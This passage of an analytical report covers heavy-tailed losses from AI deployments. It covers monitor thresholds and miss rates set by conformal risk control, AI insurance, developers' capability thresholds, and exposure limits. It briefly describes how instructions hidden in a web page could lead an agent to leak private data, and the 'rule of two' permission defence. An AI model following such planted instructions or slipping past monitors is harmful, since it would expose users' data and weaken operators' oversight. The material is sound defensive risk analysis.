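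The expected cost of a miss can be infinite even if the operator is sure that α is greater than 1. Suppose it considers every value between 1 and 2 equally likely. Each value gives a finite mean, but the means grow so fast near 1 that their average is infinite. The average cost of a miss is about $57,000 if the operator rules out values below 1.01, and about $102,000 if it rules out only those below 1.0001. No realistic amount of data could justify choosing one of these cut-offs over the other.

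The economist Martin Weitzman made a similar argument about climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Limited data leave us uncertain about how widely outcomes vary, and averaging over that uncertainty produces a heavy tail even if the underlying distribution is light-tailed. Weitzman also assumed, as is standard in economics, that an extra dollar becomes more valuable without limit as people approach having nothing. The expected value of a dollar saved for the future is then infinite, so under a cost-benefit analysis people should give up almost everything today to provide for the future. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. He did not recommend that policy, and thought the analysis needed some bound on how bad a catastrophe could be, but its result then depends heavily on the bound.

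William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that this result requires both a heavy tail and the assumption about people with almost nothing. That assumption implies that society should spend any amount to avoid a chance of ruin, however small. Nobody behaves that way towards asteroids, for example, and no budget could cover every such risk.

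Nordhaus's objection is a good reason not to treat an infinite expected loss as an automatic veto, but it does not provide a finite number to use instead. The operator can still compare the monitors without that number. The stricter monitor leaves 24 misses a year instead of 60, so it lowers the chance of a loss above any very large amount by about 60%, whatever α is, as long as the extra failures it catches are typical of misses in general. To decide whether that reduction is worth $2.4 million a year in extra reviews, the operator still needs a rough idea of how likely such a loss is.

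### Controlling the tail of a score

Another approach avoids money and controls something that people can measure on every answer. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply a method called conformal risk control to the monitor's threshold. The operator collects n labelled safe conversations and raises the alarm threshold as far as it can while keeping

(false alarms + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ target

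Adding 1 amounts to assuming that the next conversation will be a false alarm. If that conversation comes from the same distribution as the others, the probability that it is a false alarm is at most the target, averaged over the sets of conversations the operator could have collected. A 5% target requires at least 19 safe conversations, and a 0.1% target requires at least 999. The operator can control the miss rate in the same way, using harmful conversations.

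A guarantee that limits a monitor's false alarms does not limit how many harmful outputs it misses. In one set of tests, the false-alarm guarantee held for two monitors with very different detection rates. The monitor built on a model trained for that type of data caught nearly all harmful outputs, while the one built on Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, never reached 80% on red-teaming conversations.

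An error rate also treats a mild failure and a terrible one alike. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, control the expected shortfall of a harm rating instead. Suppose people rate answers from 0 (harmless) to 1, and the operator wants the worst tenth of ratings to average at most 0.25. The method works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of prompts and have the model write many answers to each. People rate every answer, and an automatic scorer gives each one a score too.
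2. For a given cut-off on the automatic score, keep only the answers below it and record the worst human rating among them for each prompt. If no answers are left, the model would decline to respond, and the rating is 0.
3. Average the worst tenth of these ratings and add a margin for sampling error, which is 1.645 standard errors for 95% confidence.
4. Repeat this for other cut-offs, and choose the highest one at which the result, there and at every lower cut-off, is at most 0.25.
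5. In use, sample answers until one scores below the chosen cut-off, or decline.

With 6,000 prompts, step 3 averages the 600 worst ratings. If they average 0.240 with a standard error of 0.005, the result is 0.248 and the cut-off passes. Raising a cut-off can only add answers, so the worst rating for a prompt cannot fall. This lets the operator search the cut-offs in order. Because the method records the worst answer it keeps, the limit holds for any kept answer.

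In the experiment, Llama 2 7B wrote 40 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from a collection designed to provoke toxic text. An existing toxicity classifier supplied simulated human ratings, and a deliberately biased version of it served as the automatic scorer. The researchers used 60% of the prompts to choose the cut-off and the rest to test it. They set targets between 0.15 and 0.35 for the average of the worst half, quarter and tenth of the simulated human ratings, and the averages on the test prompts stayed at or below those targets. The model needed fewer attempts to find an acceptable answer when the automatic scores agreed more closely with the simulated human ratings.

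Unusually, the guarantee makes no assumption about the language model or the quality of the scorer. It requires future prompts to come from the same distribution as the sample, and the main version holds only approximately, for large samples. It also covers a fairly common kind of tail. The worst tenth of 6,000 prompts is 600 prompts, which is plenty of data, but the worst 0.1% is only six. At the hypothetical base rate, a sample of 6,000 would probably contain no harmful requests.

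The bigger obstacle is that ratings stop at 1 and money does not. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, have a version that works for samples of any size, and it shows what happens when the largest possible loss grows. Their bound treats the next case as though it will cost B, the largest loss possible. If N sampled cases all turn out to cost nothing, the tightest bound on the average of the worst tenth is

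B / (0.1 × (N + 1))

For a $10 million cap and 6,000 requests, this bound is about $17,000 per request for the worst tenth of requests. In the hypothetical deployment, that tenth is 12 million requests a year, so the operator would have shown only that its annual loss is below about $200 billion. To lower the bound on the average request to the 1.5 cents assumed in the example, the operator would need 667 million requests without a loss, which is more than five years of traffic. Without a cap, B is infinite, so the bound is infinite too.

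*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that future data resemble past data. Its method adjusts the cut-off after every answer, tightening it when recent losses run above the target and loosening it when they run below. Even if an adversary chooses the losses, the expected shortfall of the losses so far exceeds the target by at most an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of answers.

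That allowance can be very large for rare events. For the worst tenth of ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, the proven constants give an allowance of about 0.32 after 10,000 answers and 0.03 after a million. For the worst 0.1%, reducing it to 0.1 would take more than 6 trillion answers. The method may do better in practice, but losses must still lie in a known range, and the system needs feedback on the loss from each answer. In the hypothetical deployment, an unnoticed miss would enter the calculation as a loss of zero and loosen the cut-off.

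### How insurers handle the tail

An operator that cannot absorb the largest losses can try to insure against them. Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula for pricing AI insurance, in which the insurer multiplies severity, probability and exposure, adjusts the result for the system's design, the sector and the risk of many customers failing together, and divides by one minus its profit margin. Suppose the insurer adds 50% for correlated failures, wants a 10% margin and makes no other adjustment. The hypothetical operator's premium would then be $3 million a year if α is 1.5 and $11 million if α is 1.1.

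Insurers can avoid much of that disagreement by limiting what they pay. If the policy covers only the first $1 million of each miss, the two premiums are about $2.8 million and $4.7 million. The insurer then needs to know little about the far tail, but the operator still bears any loss above $1 million per miss.

Total limits on AI policies are still low for large deployments. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists one specialist insurer that raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026 and another that offers $50 million. Trout and colleagues say that the largest companies will need 10 to 100 times as much. For the hypothetical operator, a $50 million limit could be ample or nearly useless, depending on α. A single loss would exceed it about once in 5,900 years at an α of 1.5, once in 195 years at 1.1 and once in four years at 0.65.

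Other insurers are leaving the market. Since 1 January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley has filed a much broader exclusion that also applies to policies covering company directors and professional errors. Older policies that don't mention AI may still cover some losses by accident, and disputes over those would probably go to court.

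Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where insurers had taken any visible position, 53% of the combinations were covered, 27% were unclear and 20% were excluded. These figures come largely from insurers' public claims, including marketing, so insurers would probably pay out on fewer than 53% of these combinations.

The hardest risk to insure is the failure of a model that many customers share. Three companies supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use, so one fault could lead to thousands of claims at once. Leung and colleagues found no public insurance product that covers losses accumulating across insurers' customers in this way. Trout and colleagues recommend that ordinary policies exclude losses from upstream model failures for now. This exclusion may be difficult to apply because, without detailed logs, nobody can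 tell whether the model or the customer's configuration caused a loss.

Policies also need to define what counts as one loss. If a single fault sends wrong payments to ten customers, a per-claim limit could apply once or ten times. After 11 September 2001, insurers fought over billions of dollars because it was unclear whether the attacks on the two towers counted as one event or two.

For society-wide catastrophes, Trout and colleagues consider catastrophe bonds, government guarantees and a mutual owned by the developers as alternatives to ordinary insurance. If a commercial insurer asks for a government backstop, that is a sign that it cannot price the risk.

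### Developers' thresholds

The catch rates and the forecast of policy violations in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card are useful inputs for a loss calculation, but they don't measure how large the losses would be, so they are not enough to estimate a loss distribution.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI instead requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This approach resembles the worst-case rule because the decision depends mainly on what the model could help someone do and does not require a numerical probability.

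A good reason for deciding by threshold is that no test described so far could reliably distinguish a 1-in-a-million annual chance of a harm that has never happened from a 1-in-10,000 chance. If the harm would cause $200 billion in damage, the expected annual loss is $200,000 at the lower probability and $20 million at the higher one. However, a threshold gives no way to weigh the remaining risk against the benefits once the safeguards are in place, or to compare two models in the same category.

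### Limiting exposure

An operator that cannot estimate the tail can change the deployment so that the decision depends less on it. Suppose the payment system limits total payouts by all copies of the assistant to $20,000 a day. Losses from wrong payments then cannot exceed $7.3 million a year, whatever the base rate, the miss rate or α. With only a $1 million cap per miss, losses could reach $1.2 billion if the monitor failed for a year and missed all 1,200 harmful requests. Under the daily limit, a person has to approve legitimate payments above it. At $5 each, 1,000 approvals a day would cost $1.8 million a year.

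Permissions can also remove a whole route to harm. Trout and colleagues describe a "rule of two", under which an agent may do at most two of the following: read untrusted material, see private data, and send information out or make important changes. An agent that can read both web pages and private data therefore can't send anything out, so an attacker who hides instructions in a web page can't use it to steal the data. Leung and colleagues argue that companies should fix this weakness in the system's design before they look for insurance against it.

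Many organisations do not set such limits. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, cites a survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary and only 22% applied access controls consistently. Choi uses a theoretical model to show why this could hold back deployment. A firm chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. Wider deployment makes a breach both more likely and more damaging, and the model assumes that more capable systems also get more authority. If the firm chooses the best level of security spending, its most profitable amount of deployment is

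capability + readiness + 1 − 2√(severity × capability)

Readiness is how well the firm has adapted its work to AI. The formula applies when severity times capability is at least 1. With a readiness of 5 and a severity of 4, raising capability from 1 to 4 lowers the best amount of deployment from 3 to 2. The firm deploys less because the extra damage from better AI outweighs the extra productivity. If better containment cuts severity to 1, the same improvement in capability raises deployment from 5 to 6. These numbers have no real units, and the result does not hold if capable systems do not need more authority. The model uses expected losses, so it cannot be used when the mean loss is infinite.

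The operator can also release the system in stages. It might first send the assistant 1% of the planned traffic, watch for problems and expand if it finds none. At 1%, the expected number of misses falls from 60 a year to 0.6.

| Tail index | 99.9% VaR, full release | 99.9% VaR, 1% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $15 million | $0.7 million |
| 1.1 | $221 million | $3.4 million |
| 0.65 | $224 billion | $188 million |

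By this measure, a small release helps most when the tail is heaviest. Expected loss, however, falls only in proportion to traffic, and if it is infinite, a smaller release does not make it finite.

A first stage without misses provides little evidence about the tail, though. In three months at 1% of traffic, the operator would expect 0.15 misses, so the chance of seeing none is 86%. If one does occur, it will probably cost less than $30,000. The first stage can expose frequent faults, confusing instructions and a higher false-alarm rate than expected, but it may attract fewer attackers than the full release. An operator that expands a hundredfold after three months without a miss has limited its losses during those months, but it is then exposed to the full tail with almost no new evidence about α.
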